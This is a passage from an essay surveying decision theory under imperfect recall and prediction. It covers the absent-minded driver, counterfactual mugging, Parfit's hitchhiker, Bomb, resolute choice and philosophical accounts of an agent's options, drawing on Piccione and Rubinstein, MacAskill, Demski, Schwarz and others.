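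Here r is an ordinary fact about how often he is tired, but the hard cases have no such number. Suppose two companies write driving software independently. One program calculates the best p and returns 2/3. The other does the same calculation by another method, rounds the result, and returns 0.7. To decide whether the programs count as one function, we would have to know what the second would return if the first returned 0.5. But the first program's output follows from its code, as 7336 follows from 6288 + 1048, so we would be asking what would happen if a mathematical fact were different. Philosophers call this a counterpossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory theory of counterpossibles. They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be false. Barnett thinks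 the difficulty counts against FDT, and argues that the theory relies on the wrong kind of counterfactual.

Asking "What if I used a different decision procedure?" instead doesn't remove the difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has studied the procedure the agent really uses. The agent would have to imagine her predicting as if that procedure behaved like the new one, which is the original question again. The same difficulty arises in UDT1.1, where M(f, E) is the probability of an outcome if the agent implemented a mapping that it may not in fact implement.

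In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent's choice depends on how the predictor makes her prediction. In the version Barnett quotes, she may have relied on a detailed study of the agent's childhood, or on a gene that determines the choice. If she reasons through the agent's decision, under FDT she counts as running the same computation as the agent, and the agent takes one box. If she only reads the gene, she is more like a doctor checking for the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, and the agent takes both boxes. The payoffs and the 99% accuracy can be identical in the two cases. An EDT agent doesn't have to distinguish them, and takes one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

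At these stakes, an FDT agent should take only box B even if the prediction depends very little on its choice. Leaving box A gives up $1,000, which is worthwhile if it raises the probability of the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The agent can therefore be quite unsure how closely the predictor's model matches its own procedure and still know what to do. The tired driver has less room for error, because his payoffs are close together and any change in r above 1/2 changes his best p.

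## Keeping to a strategy when the situations can be told apart

The driver follows one instruction at both intersections because he can't tell them apart. An agent who *can* recognise her situation could depart from her plan, so if she should still carry it out, there must be a different reason. UDT and FDT both imply that she should carry it out, and some philosophers who accept neither theory agree.

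### A conflict that comes from forgetting

A plan can conflict with later judgement even without absentmindedness. In the left-or-right game, the agent sees chance's move but forgets it before the last step. When she sees that chance has moved left, she wants to give up her plan of stopping. She knows exactly where she is at that point, so the conflict doesn't depend on a choice between thirding and halving.

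Piccione and Rubinstein note that an agent who can wait to see chance's move before deciding on the last step does better than one who decides beforehand. They say a complete model should specify whether she can choose when to decide, and how much she can use what she knows now to influence a choice she will make after forgetting it.

In *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, Halpern and Moses describe the agent by a "local state" that contains all the information she has at a given moment. Her strategy assigns an action to each local state, so a change of plan can affect her last step only if her local state at that step includes the plan she is following.

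In the games studied in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), each player chooses a computer program, whose internal states determine which situations it can tell apart. Choosing a program that remembers more may reduce the player's utility. Under natural assumptions about these reductions, planning in advance and reconsidering at every step lead to the same equilibria.

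The conflict in the left-or-right game therefore disappears once we specify whether the agent's new instruction will get through. If it will, matching chance's move was the best plan from the start. If it won't, stopping is still the best choice after a left move.

### Counterfactual mugging

In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov posted a problem on LessWrong in which the conflict remains even though the agent forgets nothing. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money.

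| Her strategy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, she would choose to be someone who pays. Once she has seen tails, she knows that paying can only lose her $100.

LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* sets out what the main theories recommend. She refuses under CDT because paying can't change how the coin fell. She also refuses under EDT because, although paying would be good evidence about what Omega would have done on heads, she already knows the coin didn't land heads. She pays under UDT because she evaluates the strategy as she would have before the toss.

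Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect for paying to be the better strategy. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability q, whichever strategy she has. Paying is then worth 5,000q − 50 on average and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 50.5%.

People's intuitions depend on how the case is described. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has argued that most people say they would pay if Omega is a regular part of the environment and often makes such offers. But in that version, paying today can earn money in later rounds, so even a causal decision theorist may pay. For the one-off version, which is the real test, Nesov noted that the slogan "rationalists should win" could be a reason to refuse.

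LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* discusses a card game by Scott Garrabrant that has the same structure but needs no supernatural predictor, only an opponent who knows the player's strategy. The player draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to her opponent. The opponent then states a probability p that the card is high, and has an incentive to state it honestly. The player loses p² dollars. If she always shows a low card, her opponent will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose nothing on low cards and a whole dollar on high ones, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, her opponent says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. Her best strategy therefore requires her to hide a low card even though showing it would save her 25 cents.

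### Parfit's hitchhiker

In another problem, from Derek Parfit, a woman is stranded in a desert without money. A passing driver will take her to town only if he believes she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive, and he is very good at telling whether people mean what they promise. Once she is in town, paying gains her nothing, so she would refuse under either CDT or EDT. If she can foresee this, the driver can too, and he leaves her to die.

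In the hitchhiker's case, the woman who pays is the one who gets the lift. In counterfactual mugging, the person who hands over $100 never receives anything, and the $10,000 would have gone to the person she would have been if the coin had landed heads. *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a 2024 post summarised on LessWrong, calls the first case "all-upside" and the second "mixed-upside". This difference limits how far the hitchhiker's case can support updatelessness, because someone can agree that she should pay because people like her survive, and still deny that anyone should give up money for the benefit of a person who doesn't exist.

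### Resolute choice and cohesive decision theory

Philosophers defended something like the updateless answer before UDT existed. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen contrasted sophisticated and resolute choosers. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and considers only plans that she expects to carry out. In the desert, she realises that she would later refuse to pay, so she can only hope that the driver misjudges her. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and later acts on it because it is her plan. McClennen's main argument was that she gets the practical benefits of commitment without paying for contracts or other devices to bind herself.

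Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines several arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some rely on the claim that it is rational not to reconsider a settled plan. Others start by evaluating ways of deliberating and conclude that it is rational to act on a beneficial one, even when that means choosing against one's present preferences. The first kind suits a hitchhiker who pays without reconsidering, but is less useful for one who has already started to wonder why she should pay.

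In David Gauthier's version, from his 1994 article *Assure and Threaten*, an agent should carry out a plan if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker passes this test, since without the plan she would be dead, but a person who has seen Omega's coin land tails fails it, since without the plan she would have kept her $100. The test therefore supports keeping to a plan in the all-upside case but not in the mixed one.

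A symmetric version of the mugging challenges this distinction. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent who always pays gains $9,900 every time, while one who never pays gains nothing. Yet on either result, an agent who treats her choice on the other result as fixed saves $100 by refusing. An agent who ignores what her strategy requires in situations that didn't arise is therefore certain to end up poorer than one who always pays. But refusing in the original mugging doesn't guarantee a worse outcome, and a follower of Gauthier can pay in the symmetric version and still refuse in the original.

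Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, goes further than Gauthier. He describes a cohesive decision theory, in which the agent compares comprehensive strategies, each assigning an act to every decision problem she might face. She evaluates them by her initial beliefs and values, and follows the best one. On this theory, she should pay Omega. The theory is close to UDT, but doesn't require her to think of herself as a computation that may be running in several places. It has a causal and an evidential form. On the causal form, she should still take both of Newcomb's boxes if a predictor filled them before she was born, because no strategy she could adopt affects the contents.

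Another argument for choosing by strategy depends on whether a decision theory recommends its own adoption. Meacham takes this test from Brian Skyrms, who called rules that pass it self-recommending. EDT fails it in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. An evidential agent takes both boxes whatever she sees, so she nearly always finds only the $1,000. Before seeing the boxes, she would have judged it better to follow a rule of taking one box regardless. Meacham allows that a rule needn't recommend itself to someone who expects to forget what she knows, acquire different values or give in to temptation, but the agent with the transparent boxes expects none of these.

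### Does the earlier plan have any authority?

In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), Brian Hedden denies that a past plan can bind the present agent. He defends time-slice rationality, the view that what a person ought rationally to do at a given time depends only on her mental states at that time. An intention she formed yesterday matters now only through her current beliefs and desires. The hitchhiker in town believes she is safe and wants to keep her money, so her earlier resolve gives her no reason to pay. She could foresee the bad result, but that doesn't show that any of her choices was irrational. A group of people can likewise do badly together even though each of them acts sensibly.

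The absent-minded driver can accept all of this. He isn't bound by what he decided in the bar, because he can work out 2/3 again at an intersection from what he knows there. An updateless agent doesn't need loyalty to her past self either, since under UDT she evaluates strategies *now*, using the probabilities she held before her observations. Hedden and a defender of UDT can therefore agree that rationality concerns the agent at a time. They disagree about whether an agent who has seen tails should still give weight to what would have happened on heads.

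MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, proposes keeping part of each view by evaluating acts, characters and rules separately, all by their causal consequences. It can then be best to be the sort of person who pays the driver, even though the act of paying is irrational. He compares this to consequentialist ethics, where someone may do more good by never calculating whether to keep a promise. Abram Demski, who defends UDT in replies to the post, objects that agents using CDT or EDT would choose to install FDT in many of the problems under discussion, while agents using FDT would choose to keep it. Demski thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should recommend the best acts, but MacAskill sees nothing wrong with a mismatch between them.

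*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) instead leaves ordinary decision theory alone and attributes the updateless recommendations to a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self. Someone could then carry out a costly plan without claiming that it is the best choice from her present standpoint. The proposal may make paying Omega sound less absurd, but it doesn't show that she has a reason to cooperate with her past self. Defenders of UDT may also feel that it gives up the word "rational" to ordinary decision theory before anyone has ruled out a single theory that covers both ordinary and updateless recommendations.

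### Infinitely many choices

An agent who decides each case separately can do badly even when there is no predictor. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described such a case in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, of sizes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each piece is worth its size to Eve. He offers her the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered her every piece by the end of the second minute. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10.

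As Meacham explains, Eve considers each piece separately and sees no reason to refuse it. If she will take infinitely many others, refusing this one won't save her. If she will take only finitely many others, taking this one does no harm. So she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all. Unlike the driver, she always knows which offer she is considering.

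Planning ahead helps Eve, although she has no best plan. If she takes only the first n pieces, she gets 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which increases with n but never reaches 1. Meacham's convention for such cases permits any option close enough to the upper limit, such as taking the first 100 pieces. Eve then has to stop at an arbitrary point, even though taking one more piece would be harmless, as would taking another after that.

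Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that standard decision theory isn't at fault. If Eve could bind herself to a future course of action, she would bind herself to taking a finite number of pieces. In their view, the case depends on her inability to do this and doesn't show that she is irrational. They use "binding" to mean having an extra option that takes the agent straight to the outcome of a plan. Greater willpower wouldn't help Eve if she followed standard decision theory, because she would only use her willpower to carry out the choices the theory recommends. Meacham turns their verdict into the general principle that bad results don't count against a decision theory if they befall only agents who can't bind themselves.

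Meacham shows that the principle has unexpected consequences, using another case of Arntzenius's. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. EDT recommends the Red Sox whichever she hears, because that bet pays more if she wins and loses less if she loses. An agent who follows EDT therefore always bets on the Red Sox and expects to lose $7 over the series. A causal agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and expects to win $7.

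If the evidential agent could bind herself before hearing the predictions, she would commit to the Yankees, so her loss is excusable under the principle. The causal agent's loss in Newcomb's problem is not excusable if the prediction came before her birth, because she would take both boxes even if she could bind herself. A principle meant to protect standard decision theory in general would therefore favour EDT over CDT on whose followers end up richer. Meacham thinks we should reject the principle. Eve's trouble still calls for an explanation, even if she would avoid it given an option she doesn't have.

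### Bomb

Critics of FDT have looked for cases where keeping to the best strategy is plainly wrong. In MacAskill's case Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to see which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the simulation took Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nothing she does can affect anyone's future predictions.

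According to MacAskill, FDT tells her to take Left. An agent who would take Left here saves $100 and almost never finds a bomb there. Judged in advance, Left is the better policy unless avoiding the bomb is worth more than 10²⁶ dollars, which is $100 multiplied by a trillion trillion. But she can see the bomb, so she already knows what each option will bring. MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the best outcome. CDT and EDT both satisfy this principle here by telling her to take Right.

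Demski replies that she is like a gambler who took a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and complains on losing it. He argues that a decision problem has to include an account of how agents come to face it, and that we should judge a strategy by how it does under that whole process. The comparison fits the probabilities well, but a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the woman in front of the boxes can still save herself. Demski has to say that she should use the odds that applied before she knew she was in the unlucky case. MacAskill denies this, so the analogy can't settle the matter. Like counterfactual mugging, Bomb is a mixed-upside case, because the person who burns is not one of the people who save $100.

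An agent that evaluates strategies from an earlier standpoint can still use what it has learned since. MacAskill imagines someone who used to expect to prefer avocado to hummus, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He thinks that maximising by the prior would make her order avocado. Demski answers that a strategy can specify different actions for different discoveries, and that "order whichever I turn out to like" is better than "order avocado" even by her old beliefs. Choosing a strategy by her old beliefs and choosing an action by her current ones lead to different actions only when her response to one observation affects what she gets after another, as it does with Omega.

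Another commenter on MacAskill's post points out that Bomb doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, the best strategy is to take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one, so UDT, like MacAskill, recommends Right when there is a bomb. If it saw a bomb, then someone who sees a bomb can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. A selfish person might reason that if she is the simulation, nothing she chooses will matter to her, and if she is real, Left will kill her, so she would take Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it uses preferences about how the whole world goes, which don't single out one of several copies as "me". The commenter considers this a problem for applying UDT to people, who plausibly do care about themselves in this way, but not for designing an AI, which needn't be given such values. Someone replies that even the selfish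 person would have wanted to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter answers that she didn't bind herself, and has no reason now to act as if she had.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by stressing that the agent and the predictor both depend on the same decision procedure. That explains why an FDT agent takes Left, but a critic can accept the dependence and still think a visible bomb matters more. The assumption of a shared procedure also needs support, because MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every answer ours shows without one, and omits it from the others. Nothing in the machinery determines whether the foreign sign means the same as ours, in which case the calculators compute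 different functions, or the opposite, in which case they compute the same one.

Demski accepts that this is a serious difficulty for FDT, but holds that UDT avoids it in any problem we can draw as a tree with one player. UDT then recommends the planning-optimal strategy, even if another strategy looks better from some later point. This makes the theory precise, but doesn't show why the start of the tree should take priority over the agent's current position.

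### Blackmail and other ways to be trustworthy

Schwarz gives a more everyday case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A man can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. FDT tells him to refuse, because blackmailers rarely approach people who would refuse. Schwarz finds this advice insane, since the man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

Even in advance, refusing is the better strategy only if the blackmailer is extremely reliable. Suppose ruin would cost the man $1,000,000, and the blackmailer approaches him whenever she predicts that he will pay. If she is right 99.9% of the time, a man who would refuse faces a 0.1% chance of ruin, an expected cost of $1,000, while a man who would pay loses about $1. Refusing is better only if she errs less than about once in a million predictions. If she is less reliable than that, paying is the right choice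 according to both UDT and Schwarz.

Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better overall. Someone who is already facing blackmail, or looking at a full transparent box, does better by following CDT. FDT agents gain by facing better problems, but an environment could also punish them for following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, where outcomes depend only on how the agent behaves. MacAskill objects that they haven't managed to define this class. Demski answers that a single-player tree cannot represent an unfair problem, so the claim is exact for problems that such a tree can represent.

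In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and used FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man might not exist. He values existing, so under FDT he should have children and be miserable. The objection depends on FDT's claim that his choice and his father's vary together, so it has less force against choosing by strategy in general. If the man evaluates his strategy by its causal effects, as in the causal form of Meacham's theory, his father's choice doesn't count because he can't change it.

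Schwarz suggests changing what the agent values as another way to get many of the benefits of resolute choice. A proud man would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer, and a hitchhiker who values keeping her word at more than $1,000 will pay the driver under CDT. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would give it CDT and concern for others. People's willingness to keep costly promises is therefore poor evidence that they choose by strategy. But pride and honesty would not lead anyone to pay Omega, because a person who has seen tails has promised nothing.

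### Which earlier standpoint?

Anyone who holds that an agent should follow the plan that looked best earlier has to say *how much* earlier. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the probability of 1/2 in Omega's problem comes from. The exact value matters little, because paying is the better strategy as long as the earlier probability of heads is above 1/101, or just under 1%. But the agent's probability could be far from 1/2 if Omega used a mathematical fact instead of a coin, such as whether the millionth digit of π is even. An agent who can't calculate the digit gives each answer a probability of 1/2, but one who could have calculated it from the start was never uncertain, so there was no earlier time when paying looked good to them.

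The choice of standpoint can also reverse the recommendation. Suppose there might be a second predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. An agent who has met Omega, but hasn't yet seen the coin, can ignore the second predictor and should plan to pay. Before meeting either, she must compare $4,950 times her chance of meeting Omega with $10,000 times her chance of meeting the second predictor. She should plan to pay only if the second predictor is less than about half as likely to turn up as Omega. UDT and cohesive decision theory avoid this ambiguity by going back to the agent's initial beliefs, but those beliefs may have been poorly informed, and she may be unable to reconstruct them.

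Reasoning this way can also go badly when several agents do it. Demski says his account of the best strategy covers neither problems with several players nor uncertainty about mathematics. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If Alice swerves whenever she learns Bob never will, Bob gains by becoming someone who never swerves and making sure she knows it. She can protect herself by deciding to go straight whatever she learns about him, but if he makes the same decision about her, they crash.

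## Which options the agent has

In Chicken, Alice can protect herself by deciding to go straight whatever she learns about Bob, but only if a decision she makes now can settle what she does later. More generally, an agent can choose the best strategy only if that strategy is one of its options. People who describe a decision problem usually just list the options, but in the driver's case people disagree about what the options are.

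### Questions the tree leaves open

In their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the tree leaves open whether the agent can choose when to decide, whether it plans before it sets out, whether it can change its strategy on the way and then change it again, and whether it can use random devices. Under perfect recall, the answers make no difference to what the agent should do, but they matter a great deal for the driver.

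Being able to decide late can help or hurt the agent. In the left-or-right game, it raises her average payoff from 3 to 3.5 if she can pass her instruction to her later self. A thirding driver who chooses p on the road, assuming it will hold from then on, settles on 4/9 instead of the planned 2/3. Judged from the bar, this lowers his expected payoff by 4/27, so he would be better off if he couldn't reconsider.

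A different problem arises if the driver can revise his plan more than once. In defining time consistency, Piccione and Rubinstein assume that whatever he decides at one intersection will still hold at the next. They add that he would be naive to expect this if he knew he could revise his plan again there.

Letting the driver revise p only once doesn't solve the problem, because he would need to know whether he had already done so. Suppose a dashboard button changes p but works only once. He could press it at the first intersection, find that it no longer worked at the second, and work out where he was. The rule that all points in an information set must offer the same actions excludes such a button.

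### From no coin to a reliable mark

The driver's payoffs stay the same in every row of this table. Only the rules he can follow change.

| What the driver has | Best rule he can follow | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always continue | 1 |
| A fair coin, tossed once at each intersection | Exit on heads | 1.25 |
| A die | Exit on a 1 or a 2 | 1.33 |
| A red lamp at one exit and a green lamp at the other, in an order he doesn't know | Exit only at the red lamp | 2 |
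| A sign at each exit that gives its number correctly 80% of the time | Exit only where the sign reads "second" | 2.72 |
| A mark he reliably makes on passing an exit | Exit only if he sees the mark | 4 |

He can use a fair coin instead of a die, though it may take longer. At each intersection he tosses it twice, exits on two heads, continues on one head and one tail, and tosses twice again on two tails. This gives him a one-third chance of exiting at each intersection he reaches.

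The lamps are worth more than the die, although they give him no information about where he is. If the two orders are equally likely, half the time he meets the red lamp first and ends up in the bad area, and the other half he gets home. The lamps help because they guarantee that he acts differently at the two intersections.

The sign gives him some information, so his rule now needs an instruction for each reading, and his options are pairs of instructions. Suppose the two signs make their errors independently. The table gives his payoff for each pair of instructions, depending on which signs are right.

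| On reading "first" | On reading "second" | Both right (64%) | Only the sign at exit 1 right (16%) | Only the sign at exit 2 right (16%) | Both wrong (4%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Exit | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.72 |
| Continue | Continue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exit | Exit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exit | Continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.32 |

If he follows the signs, he gets past the first exit with probability 0.8. At the second, he has a 0.8 chance of home and a 0.2 chance of the motel, worth 3.4 on average. His expected payoff from the start is therefore 0.8 × 3.4 = 2.72. Rolling a die as well wouldn't improve on this.

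Following a sign that is right with probability s is worth s + 3s². When s is 1/2, the sign is no better than a fair coin, and following it is worth 1.25. If s is above about 0.61, the agent should follow the sign. If s is between 1/2 and about 0.61, he should always continue when the sign reads "first" but roll a die to decide when it reads "second".

The average payoff also depends on whether the errors are linked. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone has swapped the two signs, which are otherwise correct. Following them gets him home 80% of the time and to the bad area 20% of the time, for an average payoff of 3.2.

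Even with a sign at each intersection, the driver is still absentminded, because both signs may read "first" and he won't remember having already seen one that did. He can choose to continue wherever the sign reads "first", but not specifically at the first intersection.

### What counts as an act in Savage's framework

In Savage's framework, where states don't depend on what the agent does, an act is a function from states to outcomes. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, gives the example of someone who finds a berry that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. Eating it is an act that leads to a pleasant snack in one state and to poisoning in the other. This description doesn't specify which berry it is, so the agent can evaluate the act without knowing.

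The driver's table for the signs has the form Savage requires. Nothing the driver does affects whether a sign is right, so the columns are states, and each row is an act. Each row is also a complete strategy. An act in Savage's framework doesn't have to be a single movement, so it can be what we would ordinarily call a plan.

Suppose the driver instead uses "I am at the first intersection" and "I am at the second intersection" as his states. Exiting leads to 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second. Continuing leads to 1 at the second, but at the first the outcome depends on what he does next. Piccione and Rubinstein also deny that these are states in Savage's sense, because whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on what he does at the first, and therefore on what he does at the second.

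Aumann, Hart and Perry hold in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver controls only his present movement. Anyone who agrees will reject that "consequently", because the driver's location doesn't depend on his present movement.

Piccione and Rubinstein's step from one intersection to the other depends on the premise that the driver does the same thing at both. This premise holds if he is choosing a rule, but it begs the question if he is choosing a single movement. We therefore can't use Savage's requirement to decide which he is choosing, because we have to settle what the act is before we can ask which facts are independent of it.

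Game theorists are similarly divided. Halpern and Pass treat the strategy as the basic object of choice, and contrast this with approaches that treat the action as basic. They note that researchers have written at length about what an agent should believe at an information set, but much less about which strategies it can switch to there.

### Propositions an agent can make true

Philosophers have mostly discussed options when asking what an agent ought to do given her information. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, imagines a passer-by in Times Square who sees a man point a gun at a crowd. The man is an actor and the gun is a prop. In one sense she ought not to shout a warning, because it would ruin the take, but given what she knows, she ought to. Similarly, a driver at the second intersection ought in one sense to exit, but given what he knows, he ought to roll his die.

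In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that an option is a proposition the agent can make true. This proposal needs some restriction. As Schwarz understands ability, an agent can make a proposition true if some decision available to her would bring it about. If the driver is at the second intersection, he can therefore make it true that he exits there, by turning off. If that counted as an option, it would be worth 4, and he would choose it because he is at the second intersection, which he doesn't know.

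On David Lewis's stricter definition, an agent's options are the most detailed propositions she can make true at will, and together they must cover all the relevant possibilities without overlapping. Schwarz shows in *What are our options? (again)* that this often leaves an agent with no options at all. In his example, Bob is in front of a button that works a light, but he isn't sure that it does. Whatever Bob does, he does in front of a working light switch, so the most detailed propositions he can make true all include that fact and leave out the possibility that the button does something else. Similarly, when the driver is at the second intersection, the most detailed propositions he can make true are "I exit at the second" and "I continue at the second", which leave out the possibility that he is at the first.

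As a repair, Schwarz earlier suggested that the agent must be able to make each thing an option implies either true or false. This rules out "I exit at the second intersection", because the driver can't make it false that he is at the second. But Schwarz now considers the repair too weak, since it seems to allow "Bob presses the button if and only if it is a light switch". The driver's counterpart is "I exit if and only if this is the second intersection". He can make this true at the first intersection by continuing and at the second by exiting, and doing so both times would get him home. But he can't tell at either intersection which movement would make it true.

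In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz considers a requirement that handles this better. It counts a proposition as an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it merely by making a decision. Suppose she has two berries and knows that one is a blueberry and the other is poisonous, but not which is which. She may be certain that she can eat the blueberry, since she could pick up either one, but no decision will make her certain that she will eat it. Likewise, the driver can become certain that he exits here by deciding to exit, but no decision will make him certain that he exits at the second intersection.

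It is less clear whether a whole strategy counts as an option on the road. If the driver takes it for granted that he does the same thing at both intersections, deciding to exit makes him certain that he exits wherever he can. But if he is at the second intersection, he has already continued at the first, and no decision can now make it true that he exits everywhere. "Exit everywhere" would then meet the requirement about certainty but not the one about ability, whereas in the bar it meets both.

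### Attempts and decisions

An agent can also fail to do what she chooses. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002), John Pollock rejected the assumption that agents can always perform the acts they choose between.

This can change the driver's best choice. Suppose he has no die, but his steering is so bad that an attempt to exit works only one time in three and otherwise leaves him on the highway. If he lists his options as "exit" and "continue", he values always exiting at 0 and always continuing at 1, so he continues. If he lists "try to exit" instead of "exit", always trying gives him a 2/3 chance of continuing at each intersection and an expected payoff of 4/3, because his bad steering randomizes his exits as a die would. Always trying to exit beats always continuing whenever his attempts work some of the time but less than two-thirds of it.

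Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions instead of outward actions. In Hedden's example of a risky act, a hiker named Jane reaches a fast-flowing creek. She is able to wade across, and this would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden thinks she ought not to wade across. Mullen (2018) similarly holds that an agent's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make.

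The driver can certainly decide to exit here, but can he decide to "continue once and then exit"? According to Schwarz, Hedden considers a view on which an agent can decide to do something if and only if she doesn't believe she would fail to do it if she so decided. On this view, a driver without a die can't decide in the bar to "continue once and then exit", because he won't know when he has continued once and so expects to fail. If he has a die, he can decide to roll it at every intersection, since he expects to manage that. The view therefore allows roughly the same plans as the tree, but bases them on what he believes he can carry out.

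Decisions can be blocked too. Schwarz describes a demon who watches someone's brain and will strike her down if he detects that she is about to decide to turn left. She can't decide to turn left, although her state of mind is the same as it would be without the demon. Koon argues that cases like this defeat Hedden's account, which requires that agents be able to carry out all their options and that their options depend only on their mental states. Since an interfering demon is always possible, the two requirements together would, according to Koon, leave nobody with any options. He gives up the requirement about mental states.

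The tree's requirement that every point in an information set offer the same actions resembles the one Koon rejects. Suppose road workers have closed the first exit and the driver doesn't know. He can now exit only at the second intersection, so the action at both has to be "try to exit" rather than "exit". If the chance that the first exit is closed is c, and a driver who finds it closed carries on and forgets about it, always trying to exit is worth 4c, which is better than always continuing if c is above 1/4. The tree represents the facts about the road as chances, without changing his list of actions.

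Schwarz doubts that ordinary descriptions of decisions are fine enough to distinguish an agent's options. He borrows an example from Jeffrey, in which a marksman adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman has voluntary control over thousands of slightly different ways of holding the rifle, but he couldn't describe them, and "I decide to shoot at the target" fits all of them.

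Jeffrey later suggested that an agent can choose by giving probabilities to several propositions instead of making one of them certain. This fits the driver who uses a die, since he in effect chooses to continue with probability 2/3 and exit with probability 1/3. Schwarz objects that we need to know where such probabilities come from. He imagines a robot whose command to move left usually works but may fail if the floor is slippery or a glass wall is in the way. The robot has to learn how likely the command is to work in different conditions, so it needs a way to represent the command apart from its results.

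His solution is to give each internal command its own label in the agent's probabilities. The label doesn't describe anything. The agent learns from experience what tends to follow when it chooses that label, and when it makes the choice, it becomes certain only of the label.

At an intersection, the driver would then choose between labels for his present commands, and he would assign probabilities to everything else, including where he is and what he does at the other intersection. That fits the view that only the present movement is up to him. But it doesn't settle the value of p, because an evidential decision theorist can still treat the command as evidence about the other intersection. Schwarz also allows a decision to produce a commitment instead of a movement, so a strategy can be one of the driver's options in the bar.

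### Professor Procrastinate

An agent's future conduct may also limit what she can choose now. The standard example comes from *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate, the best person for the job, to review a book. The professor has the time, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which would be worse than declining and letting the editor ask someone else.

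Suppose his review would be worth 10, someone else's 6, and no review 0. Actualists such as Jackson and Pargetter judge accepting by what would actually follow, so they say he ought to decline. Possibilists say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action he could take, and only his own failings would stop him from completing it. If he is unsure whether he would write the review, an actualist who goes by expected value would say he ought to accept if he thinks the chance that he would write it is above 60%.

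Schwarz's definition of ability suggests that if the professor is so lazy that no decision he can make today would get the review written, "accept and write" isn't one of his present options, and he should decline. But if he accepts, writing the review will be one of his options next month, so his laziness won't excuse him then for not writing it.

The driver can physically make his ideal trip, continuing at one intersection and exiting at the next, but trying harder wouldn't help him tell the intersections apart. The professor, by contrast, would succeed if he tried hard enough. A possibilist can therefore count "accept and write" among the professor's options without counting "continue once and then exit" among the driver's.

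The two views lead to different answers once the driver is on the road. Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver predicts the p he would use at the other intersection and takes it as given, as an actualist would. The driver who settles at 4/9 assumes he can choose p now for the rest of the trip, which is closer to possibilism. The agent in the left-or-right game resembles the professor even more closely. She stops after a left move only because she expects that forgetting will make her pick the wrong side later, much as the professor's laziness would undermine his plan.

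### What the agent knows about its own strategy

An agent's options also depend on whether it knows which strategy it is following. Halpern and Pass observe that most work in game theory assumes, often without saying so, that players know their own strategies. This assumption is harmless under perfect recall, but it can change the problem under imperfect recall, and the standard game tree cannot represent it.

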